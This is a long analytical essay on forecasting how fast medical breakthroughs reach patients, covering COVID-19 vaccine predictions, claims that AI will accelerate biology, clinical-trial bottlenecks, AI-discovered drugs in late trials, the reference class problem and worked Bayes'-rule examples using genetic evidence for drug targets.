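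Other forecasts also underestimated the speed of progress. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) used interviews with experts to estimate a 50 percent chance that a vaccine good enough for a strict regulator would exist by the end of April 2021. The forecasters included Jack Scannell, who had named Eroom's law. Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December 2020. In an international survey, *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19* (2020), 23 percent of doctors expected there would never be a useful vaccine. American officials, who spoke of a vaccine in early 2021, came closer than most of the specialists.

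The public's forecasts were about as accurate as the specialists'. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, surveyed 2,064 Americans and Canadians in the same weeks. Their median guesses for general availability were August and September 2021. More than a third gave dates earlier than the specialists' soonest estimates, but some of these people thought a vaccine already existed.

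The outside view, a forecast based on past vaccines, would have been even less accurate. Ball, in *The lightning-fast quest for COVID vaccines*, reports that the fastest previous vaccine took four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Topol, in *Eric Topol on the Pandemic Year*, puts the average for 21 recent successful vaccines at eight years. The specialists knew that this case was different and corrected for it by setting much earlier dates than past vaccines suggested, but their dates were still too late.

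### Which of the causes can happen again

Researchers had done much of the work behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines before the pandemic began. The vaccines deliver messenger RNA, a temporary copy of a gene, which the body's cells use to make the spike protein on the virus's surface. The immune system then learns to recognise the protein. By 1990 researchers had got cells in living mice to make proteins from injected RNA. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that it no longer set off a harmful immune reaction. In 2017 scientists studying MERS, a related virus, reported that two small changes would hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within days and gave it to the first volunteer in March.

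The vaccine took 11 months from the genome to authorisation, but the RNA technique took 30 years from the mouse experiment. Messenger RNA therefore took about as long as the other breakthroughs to be applied. The technique is a lasting gain because developers can reuse it for other diseases, but they still have to work out which protein to target for each germ, and they can prepare for that only by studying likely threats in advance.

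Developers also overlapped steps they usually take one at a time. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the American programme, found that companies combined trial phases or ran them side by side, and began large-scale manufacturing before they had results. Any developer could do this for any drug, but a company that builds a factory early for a drug with a one in ten chance of success will probably waste it.

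Governments took on most of that risk. The United States committed more than $10 billion, much of it to buy doses that might not have worked, and backed several types of vaccine at once. Governments could do the same for tuberculosis or a common cancer, but they have rarely been willing to spend so much without an emergency. The Genetic Literacy Project, which reprinted part of Ball's article, also says a repeat would depend on similar funding and urgency.

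Researchers can't arrange high infection rates, and a vaccine trial ends when enough people have caught the disease to compare the groups. In Pfizer's trial, 170 people caught Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. About 43,000 people took part, and the virus was so common that these cases accumulated in only a few months. If it had been a tenth as common, the trial would have taken roughly ten times as long. A Zika vaccine trial ran into this problem in the late 2010s, when the epidemic faded and too few volunteers caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

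The COVID-19 virus was probably also an easy target for a vaccine, as The Medicine Maker notes. Most people recover from COVID-19, so the immune system can defeat it. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and it still has no vaccine after four decades of research.

Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a virus that causes serious lung infections in babies and old people, gives some idea of how much of the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development lasts without an emergency. It used the same RNA technique as the company's COVID-19 vaccine, and scientists had known since 2013 how to hold the virus's key protein in the right shape. The first human trial began in autumn 2020, and the FDA approved the vaccine in May 2024, more than three and a half years later, compared with nine months for the COVID-19 vaccine.

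## Will AI close the gap between breakthroughs and applications?

Most past forecasters assumed that people would do the research. If AI does it instead, faster and better, the record of earlier breakthroughs may be a poor guide to the next ones. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the most detailed case for this. Amodei worked in biology before co-founding the AI company Anthropic, which he runs. He predicts that with powerful AI, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years.

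### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The five to ten years begin when such a system exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods, rather than software that analyses biologists' data.

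He argues that roughly one discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR or cheap sequencing. He thinks they depend mainly on talent, because the same few people keep making them and because many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time and make them at least ten times as often.

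The claim that CRISPR could have come sooner relies on hindsight. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and nobody could tell which of them would become a tool. The drug industry's record also casts doubt on the idea that medical progress follows from better tools. Biologists gained many tools between 1950 and 2010, while the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell steeply. Even the best tools took a long time to help patients, with CRISPR taking 11 years and messenger RNA about 30.

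The results Amodei considers likely are at the "population" level and include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, so people would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, which is still short of the 95 percent reduction he thinks possible.

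Amodei has not softened the claim since. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* he says it is just a few years away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. In January 2025, Hassabis had hoped that his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, would have a drug in human trials by the end of the year, but it missed that target.

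OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) is more cautious. It calls the body "programmable", but describes clinical trials as the real bottleneck and warns that the gains from AI "will stall" if the United States lacks the capacity to test what the models produce.

### How much time faster research would save

Amodei agrees that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, that good data is scarce, that human trials take years, and that the body's chemistry is so interconnected that changing one part has unpredictable effects elsewhere. The dispute is over how much these limits would slow down a very capable AI.

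Suppose a treatment needs 5 years of research and 10 years of human trials. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, it takes half a year, and the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. Even if the research took no time at all, the total would still be 10 years. The general rule is:

*total time = research time ÷ speed-up + trial time*

A tenfold speed-up may also be too generous for research, because much of it is laboratory work. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replies to Amodei that many of the obstacles in biology are physical, and that better computing alone won't remove them. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists have to do an experiment to find out whether a plant gene works in *E. coli*. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project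 was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with the reaction. Rodriques thinks people will have to stay involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

If researchers spend two of the five years of research waiting for cells and animals, and AI speeds up only the other three years' work tenfold, the total falls from 15 years to 12.3. McCarty thinks biologists can shorten the waiting too. One salt-marsh bacterium divides every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*, and would save time in many routine experiments. Cheaper DNA would also help, but its price per letter fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10 by 2020 and has not fallen since.

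AI can already run some experiments in the way Amodei describes. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's model GPT-5 proposed conditions for making a protein outside cells, an automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 conditions, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40 percent. The task suited AI well because the laboratory could measure success quickly and exactly.

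The next table shows what happens to the total if AI shortens the trials as well.

| Change | Research | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | |
| Research ten times as fast | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.4 times |
| The same, with trials 20 percent shorter | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 1.8 times |
| The same, with trials half as long | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.7 times |
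| The same, with trials that take one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 times |

To make the whole path from breakthrough to application ten times as fast, developers would have to finish human trials in about a year. Amodei thinks they could, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve and should have taken about two.

### More candidates for the same clinics

This calculation covers only the time one treatment takes, and AI could also increase the number of treatments. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials every year, patients would still wait ten years for the first of them, but then ten times as many treatments would arrive each year. This is the best reply to the bottleneck argument, and Amodei relies on it when he says that parallel work could make up for slow experiments.

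Testing more drugs works only if trials can grow too. Ten times as many drugs of the same quality need ten times as many patients, clinics and staff, and companies already take more than a year to find enough patients for a trial. In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Mahajan says drug developers very rarely lack interesting ideas, but testing each one is enormously expensive. He works for Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug, so he has an interest in saying that trials matter most. OpenAI agrees with him, although it sells AI to researchers and so has the opposite interest.

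Mahajan also thinks some diseases are harder to treat than others, however clever the researcher, because biology offers fewer "knobs" for controlling them. Some antibiotics block machinery that bacteria have and human cells lack. But cancer cells are almost identical to healthy ones, and they evolve quickly enough to escape many drugs that exploit the differences.

### Making failures rarer

AI could help more by raising each trial's chance of success than by adding drug candidates. Mahajan puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95 percent and says he would count a fall to 70 percent as success. That would mean six approvals for every 20 drugs tested, compared with one today.

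Fewer failures would also save time when researchers have to learn from one attempt before they can make the next. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and each failure takes four years. On average, nine failures would precede the first success, adding 36 years. With a 30 percent chance, the average would be between two and three failures, adding about nine years. The saving of about 27 years is far more than the 4.5 years saved by faster research. In practice, companies test several drugs at once, so both delays would be shorter.

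One way to reduce failures in drug trials is to choose the right patients. If a drug helps only one patient in ten, a trial that enrols everyone has to detect an average benefit a tenth as large as the benefit to responders. The number of patients needed rises with the square of the precision required, so such a trial needs roughly a hundred times as many people as one that enrols only responders. Mahajan's best example is Artera AI, a company that won FDA approval for a test that predicts whether a man with prostate cancer will benefit from hormone-blocking drugs. The company trained its model on stored samples from old Phase III trials. Another company, Unlearn.AI, uses records of past patients to simulate part of the comparison group, so trials need fewer new volunteers.

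These methods need human data, which is scarce. Trial sponsors often measure one or two things in a sample and then throw it away, and companies don't like to share what they keep. Mahajan expects the approach to produce results eventually, but admits "it is not obviously true that any of it has borne fruit yet".

### Making trials shorter

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. A small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance, so the trial has to be large. If a drug has twice the effect, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients, and regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. This is correct, but it assumes that AI will find drugs with large effects, which is the point in dispute. Prevention trials also have to wait for the disease to develop, however large the drug's effect. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy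 60-year-olds, researchers have to wait until enough untreated volunteers become ill.

OpenAI cites an estimate that AI could cut trial times by more than 20 percent, for example by finding suitable patients and spotting treatments likely to fail. In December 2025, the FDA accepted its first AI tool for drug development, which helps assess liver disease in trials. However, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. OpenAI says the FDA's own reviews have shortened from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so little time is left to save there.

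Companies could also overlap their trials, as the vaccine makers did. The gaps between trials add up to about 20 months, so closing them would save almost as much time as a 20 percent cut. But most drugs fail in Phase II, so a company that starts Phase III before it knows the Phase II results will usually waste the money. Overlapping makes sense only for candidates with good odds of success, so better candidates could also shorten the trial process.

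Measures that show a benefit early would save the most time. Some companies claim that AI can use a few months of a patient's data to predict how the patient will do years later. If they are right, a ten-year programme might take three or four years. But a treatment could improve the measure without helping the patient. In 2006 Pfizer stopped developing torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol by about 70 percent, because more people died on it than without it in a trial of 15,000 patients. Researchers discovered this only by running the kind of long trial that early measures are supposed to replace.

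### The most advanced drugs

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* found no FDA approval of an AI-discovered drug as of November 2026. It lists three such drugs that have reached Phase III or beyond.

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Stage | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis, a skin disease | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in March 2027 |
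| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase III | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase III | About October 2029 |

Zasocitinib is likely to be the first to win approval. In its two main trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, against 14 percent for a rival pill, Sotyktu. But it is doubtful whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics, and its head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term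 I would use".

Zasocitinib and GB-0895 both act on proteins that approved drugs already target. This makes them more likely to work, but it also means that people had already made the underlying biological discovery. Their approval would be good evidence that computers can help improve a molecule, but it would not show that AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

Rentosertib is a better test because AI also chose its target, a protein that, according to a lead investigator, nobody had linked to fibrosis before. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Another drug for the same disease, pamrevlumab, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a longer Phase II trial of 103 patients but failed in Phase III in 2023.

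Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed rentosertib, announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase III trial. The company calls this the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI, although GB-0895 entered Phase III in January. About 320 patients in China will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year.

Rentosertib's history so far fits the bottleneck calculation. According to OpenAI, Insilico took less than 30 months to get the drug into Phase I. The first volunteers received it around the end of 2021, and if all goes well, approval will come three or four years after the start of Phase III. That would make about two and a half years of research and eight or nine years of trials.

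In *《自然•生物技术》：英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* (2026), Insilico Medicine also makes the much larger claim that the drug reversed patients' biological age, as measured by six "ageing clocks" that estimate age from molecules in the body. Early measures like these could speed up research on ageing, and Amodei says that such research badly needs measures that a treatment can't improve without slowing ageing itself. Nobody has shown that turning back these six clocks makes people live longer, and a 12-week trial is too short to show it.

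### Why success in Phase I says little about benefit

The three leading drugs are too few to estimate a success rate, so analysts have counted how many AI-enabled drugs pass the earlier phases. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 21 of 24 had passed Phase I and 4 of 10 had passed Phase II. The Phase I success rate is far above the usual rate, and the Phase II rate is somewhat above it. But with only ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

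Roland cites more recent IQVIA Institute data, in which AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I over the latest three years. Roland calls this a substantial advantage over the institute's comparison group, programmes at companies of the same type and size that did not use AI, but does not give that group's rate. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. The institute included only programmes where it could verify that AI had played a part, which makes the comparison more reliable but leaves a small sample.

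Phase I mainly tests safety, so a pill that did nothing would pass. A company also decides for itself whether to go on to Phase II, and a start-up with a single drug has strong reasons to continue.

The pattern makes sense given how companies use AI. Roland reports that the largest share of these programmes used it to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Good design can make a drug less toxic and easier to absorb, and both help in Phase I. Whether blocking the target helps patients depends on the disease, and Phase II is usually the first real test of that. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) gives the example of an ALS drug from Verge Genomics that AI helped to identify. The drug got no further than an early trial.

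The advantage in Phase I is still useful. If AI had only helped weak drugs get through Phase I, more of them would have failed in Phase II, and Roland points out that this did not happen. Chancellor's industry-wide figures put the likelihood of approval at 6.7 percent. If the Phase I success rate rose to 75 percent and the later rates stayed the same, the likelihood would be about 10.6 percent. The same number of candidates would then yield over 50 percent more approved drugs, though about nine in ten candidates would still fail.

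### Forecasters have underestimated AI

The best reason to distrust the old base rates is that AI itself has improved faster than most people expected. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Professional forecasters and the public had greatly underestimated its progress, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 percent by September.

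In mathematics, past rates of progress were a very poor guide to 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, looked at the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. Before 2026, the record for a single year was four solutions, so a forecast based on it would have been two at most for half a year. In six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 were solved, more than in the previous 34 years combined. Experts had failed to solve many of these problems for decades, so a long history of slow progress does not prove that progress will stay slow.

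AI now proves unsolved theorems. This should make forecasters take Amodei more seriously, both because it was part of his prediction about powerful AI and because it makes the third premise of the "larger population" argument harder to defend. No earlier tool in biology could do a scientist's reasoning.

But Todd's review gives less support to forecasts of cures. The heads of AI companies, a group that includes Amodei and Hassabis, had been slightly too optimistic, unlike everyone else. The forecasts also covered things such as test scores and company revenue, which don't depend on human trials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how soon it changes society. If they are right, someone could predict AI's abilities in 2030 perfectly and still be wrong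 about its effects on medicine.

### Checking a proof and testing a treatment

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, written in a language that a computer can check, and the community that maintains the language certified it the next day. The first patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial had taken the drug ten weeks earlier, and the main results will take another three years.

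Mistakes also matter less when answers can be checked quickly. If an AI system produces 10,000 wrong proofs and one right one, a computer will pick out the right one. If the same system proposes 10,000 drugs and one of them works, testing them all in Phase II trials of 200 patients would take two million people, and some of the drugs would harm them. Drug developers therefore have to use results in cells and animals to choose which drugs to test in people, so a much better search could simply find more drugs that work in mice but not in people.

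Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Biology includes both kinds of task. A laboratory can find out within days whether a designed protein attaches to its target, so progress in protein design may come to resemble progress in mathematics. Predicting how a whole cell will respond is harder, and AI models still do it poorly, while the effect of a drug on survival takes years to measure.

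AI's ability to connect scattered facts should carry over well to finding applications. OpenAI describes a patient with a severe food allergy who started taking the approved drug dupilumab for eczema. The patient then ate wheat by accident and had no reaction, and doctors found seven more patients whose food allergies had improved on the drug. Before these findings were published, a colleague gave an anonymous version of the case to GPT-5 Pro, which ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments. This is a single case chosen by the company that makes the model, so it is weak evidence of how often such suggestions are right. But a new use for an old drug can reach patients sooner than a new drug can, because doctors already know its dose and most of its side effects.

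AI would improve drugs' odds of success most if it gave researchers a more reliable way to check whether a drug works before testing it in people. Amodei hopes AI will produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict what a drug will do in people. In Scannell and Bosley's model, raising the correlation between laboratory and patient results from 0.4 to 0.6 would increase the success rate from 21 to 52 percent when a company picks the best one in 10,000 candidates. To test whether a new model is that good, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the results of many human trials, including failed ones. They could start with old trials if companies would share the data and had kept the samples.

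## How should a forecaster weigh the base rate against the details of a new breakthrough?

People who expect AI to transform medicine think the old base rates no longer apply, and inventors often think the same about their own tools. A forecaster needs a way to give their reasons some weight without ignoring the record. Suppose a forecaster must estimate the chance that a new molecule will become a licensed treatment. A basic science journal reports that the molecule shrinks tumours in mice, a drug company helped pay for the work, and headlines promise a cure within ten years.

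### One discovery, several base rates

The mouse experiment belongs to four groups of earlier cases, and the base rate depends on which group the forecaster uses. About 5 percent of the basic science technologies that came with a promise of medical use won a licence. About 19 percent of the cancer articles that used words such as "breakthrough" led to something that doctors adopted. About 5 percent of therapies tested in animals won approval, but for cancer therapies alone the rate was 20 percent.

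Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that a single event fits into many classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main accounts of probability all have their own versions of the problem, although people usually treat it as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency. Calling 5 percent a personal degree of belief therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the forecaster still has to base that belief on one record or another.

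*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats probabilities as numbers that people construct, and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It also explains why success rates make sensible forecasts. If a forecaster gives every case in a group the same probability and wants those probabilities to add up to the number of successes, the probability must be the group's success rate. Forecasting 5 percent for each of the 101 basic science technologies gives a total of about five licences, the actual number. Forecasting 19 percent would have given about 14 too many. Each rate is right for its own group, so the forecaster has to decide which group the new case most resembles.

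### Choosing a group to suit the conclusion

That decision leaves room for abuse. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a LessWrong user called taw uses climate scientists as an example. Someone who classes them as mainstream scientists will trust them, but someone who classes them with past prophets of doom will not. With enough thought, taw writes, a person could find plausible classes "each leading to any conclusion you desire". A commenter called such disputes "reference class tennis". In medicine, a sceptic can cite the 5 percent figure and an enthusiast the 19 percent figure, each from a real study.

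In a second post, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), taw applied the method to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and classed it with other promises of eternal life, none of which has come true. Rolf Andreassen replied with a different class, technologies that bring people back from what used to count as irreversible death, such as heart transplants. Andreassen then found this class flawed because all its examples concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, and the brain works very differently.

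Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, objected in the same discussion that choosing one class out of a hundred "is assuming your conclusion". He trusts the outside view when the new case differs from a dozen past cases no more than they differ from one another. The 101 basic science technologies varied widely, so by this test a new molecule that works in mice would not stand out among them, but a treatment claimed to double the human lifespan would.

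The best protection is to choose the groups before looking up how they turned out. Taw makes an exception for classes that both sides agree on in advance, as planners can when forecasting the cost of public projects. For a medical discovery, a forecaster can write down two or three groups, using only what people knew when the discovery was announced, and then report the rate for each. The range for the mouse experiment is 5 to 20 percent, which is often precise enough. A patient deciding whether to refuse chemotherapy and wait for the new drug should make the same choice at either end of the range, though an investor might not.

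Another commenter suggested using only the cases that belong to all of the classes, which gives a smaller and more relevant class. This helps only if enough cases remain in it. The 20 percent rate for cancer therapies tested in animals comes from 15 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent.

Details are often more useful for ranking cases than for estimating their overall success rate. The trial leaders surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues could partly tell which trials would succeed, but their average forecast was further from the overall result than the 48 percent base rate from earlier industry records. A funder could therefore ask specialists to rank ten projects and use the record to estimate how many will succeed.

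### Bayes' rule with one piece of evidence

Sometimes a forecaster can measure how much a detail should matter. Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with the base rate, and is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the evidence is among successes than among failures. If the evidence is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

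The mouse experiment had money from a drug company. Waters and Prasad could check for industry funding in 70 of their 88 cancer articles.

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported industry funding | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Did not report it | 6 | 53 | 59 |
| **Total** | **11** | **59** | **70** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Old odds.** Of the 101 basic science technologies, five won a licence and 96 didn't. The odds are 5 ÷ 96, or 0.052.
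2. **Likelihood ratio.** Five of the 11 adopted articles reported industry funding (45 percent), compared with six of the 59 others (10 percent). The ratio is about 4.5.
3. **New odds.** Multiplying 0.052 by 4.5 gives about 0.23.
4. **Probability.** Dividing 0.23 by 1.23 gives about 19 percent.

So industry funding raises the estimate from 5 to 19 percent. (The cancer study's overall rate is also 19 percent, but this is a coincidence.) The same method lowers the estimate to about 3 percent for an article that reports no industry funding.

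In this table, the likelihood ratio happens to equal the ratio of the two adoption rates (5 of 11 funded articles and 6 of 59 others led to adoption). The two ratios differ in most tables, and Bayes' rule uses the likelihood ratio, which compares successes with failures.

### How far to trust the 19 percent

The arithmetic is exact, but it rests on only 11 funded articles. The likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 12, which would put the final estimate between 8 and 39 percent. That range assumes that the 5 percent base rate is exactly right, and it counts one prostate cancer treatment as two of the five funded successes.

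The example also takes its base rate from one study and its likelihood ratio from another. This is valid only if funding is as good a sign in basic science generally as it was in cancer research. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* gives some support for this, because industry involvement was the strongest predictor of testing in patients, and having an author employed by industry sped up the process about eightfold. But that figure measures how soon testing happened, so a forecaster can't use it as a likelihood ratio for winning a licence.

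Company funding and a company employee among the authors often go together, so forecasters should not count them as two separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 for each would raise the estimate to 51 percent, mostly by counting the same fact twice.

Funding may help a discovery succeed, since someone has to pay for trials, or companies may be good at picking discoveries that would have done well anyway. Companies may also prefer drugs already close to approval, but that doesn't seem to explain the pattern here. The gap is even wider without the articles whose treatments doctors adopted within five years. Among the remaining articles, four of the ten that were funded succeeded, compared with three of the 56 others.

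Which explanation is right hardly matters to a forecaster, as long as companies keep choosing in the same way, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants more treatments. If companies are only choosing discoveries that were likely to succeed anyway, paying for the ones they rejected will produce far fewer successes than the government would expect from the figures for funded articles.

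### Genetic evidence for a drug's target

Human genetics provides a better-measured sign. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target. A target has genetic support if people with certain variants of its gene have an unusually high or low risk of the disease. These variants provide a rough natural experiment on the effects of altering the target, in people instead of mice.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases that companies had worked on since 2000. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as other pairs to get from Phase I to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene. Genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III, where a drug must be shown to help patients, so it seems to reflect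 the biology of the disease.

This figure is a ratio of success rates, so it multiplies the rate, not the odds. About 7 percent of the pairings that reached human trials had genetic support. If the average likelihood of approval is 6.7 percent, as in Chancellor's figures, then programmes with genetic support succeed roughly 16 percent of the time and the rest about 6 percent. Good evidence can thus more than double a drug's chance of approval and still leave it likely to fail.

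However, this evidence is retrospective, because researchers usually discovered the genetic support after a company had started work on the drug. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* says it is therefore unclear how much genetics will help when companies use it to choose new targets. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases, so a forecaster can rely most on genetic evidence for those diseases.

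The size of the effect also depends on which records are used. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, got 2.63 from the trial data that Minikel's team had used and about 2.9 from a carefully curated public source, but only about 1.5 when they pooled several public sources. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a broader list of diseases raised the share of pairings that counted as successes from 14 to 36 percent. A higher overall success rate leaves less room for some drugs to do several times better than others. The choice of reference class therefore affects likelihood ratios as well as base rates.

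Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) looked for a combination of signs that works better than either alone. In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, they report a figure of 4.8 for targets where a variant changes the protein itself and the gene is linked to diseases in two to five areas of medicine. But they chose this combination by examining how past drugs had fared, so the advantage may shrink when someone tests it on drugs whose results are still unknown.

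All these ratios apply to drugs that have already reached human trials. A newly discovered link between a gene and a disease is much further from a treatment. Minikel and colleagues found that approved diabetes drugs targeted only two of 645 genes newly linked to type 2 diabetes, compared with four of 19 genes that cause diabetes by themselves. When genetics did motivate a drug programme, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the genetic discovery, and approval came an average of 21 years after it. Someone who reads that scientists have found hundreds of new genes for a disease should therefore expect few drugs to come from them, and should not expect any soon.

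### One discovery and the whole field

A field can progress steadily even when each discovery is unlikely to lead to an application. At a 5 percent success rate, 200 promising discoveries a year would eventually give patients about ten new applications a year. The number would vary by chance, mostly between four and 16 if the discoveries succeed or fail independently. A forecaster could predict the total fairly well without knowing which discoveries will succeed.

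A few of the successes may also matter far more than the rest. In the cancer study, five of the approved treatments made patients live longer. The median gain was 2.8 months but the average was 6.0, mainly because one combination, the antibody cetuximab with radiation for head and neck cancer, added 19.7 months. Minikel and colleagues found a similar pattern in how widely companies had used each drug target. Of the 450 targets with a drug on the market, 42 accounted for 39 percent of all target-disease pairings.

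Suppose 200 discoveries a year lead to ten applications, nine of which save 500 lives a year each, while the tenth saves 50,000. A forecaster who predicts that each discovery won't lead to the largest application will be right 199 times out of 200, but the one discovery they are wrong about will account for 92 percent of the lives saved.

A transformation would therefore require a change in the number of discoveries, their success rate, their effects or the time they take. The next table starts from 200 discoveries a year, a 5 percent success rate and a delay of 20 years.

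| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 10 applications a year |
| Twice as many discoveries | 20 a year, but only after 20 years |
| Twice the success rate | 20 a year, and sooner if the improvement helps drugs already in trials |
| Delay falls from 20 years to 10 over a decade | 20 a year for that decade, then 10 again |
| Effects twice as large | 10 a year, each worth twice as much |

A shorter delay produces only a temporary surge, because it brings forward treatments already on the way but adds no new ones. The other three changes multiply together, so if the number of discoveries, the success rate and the size of the effects all doubled, the yearly benefit would eventually be eight times as large. In practice, one change can also offset another, since extra discoveries lower the success rate if there are no extra trials to test them. Anyone who thinks that AI or another tool will transform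 medicine should be able to say which rows of the table it will change, and by how much.

### Is it too easy to predict failure?

A critic can reply that pessimism is a safe forecast here but not a sign of good judgement. Someone who had predicted failure for all 101 basic science technologies would have been right 96 times without reading any of the articles. They would also have dismissed the one technology that doctors went on to use extensively, and could not have explained how to recognise it.

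If an expert predicts failure for every discovery, the prediction is not evidence about any particular one. The expert is as likely to make it about a future success as about a future failure, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the forecaster's estimate should not change. If a newspaper quotes ten such experts, its readers may think that ten people have examined the discovery and judged it likely to fail, when all ten are only repeating the base rate.

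Under common scoring methods, a forecaster who dismisses every breakthrough can do almost as well as one who takes the small chances seriously. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a forecast of zero for all 101 technologies would score 0.050, and a forecast of 5 percent would score 0.047.

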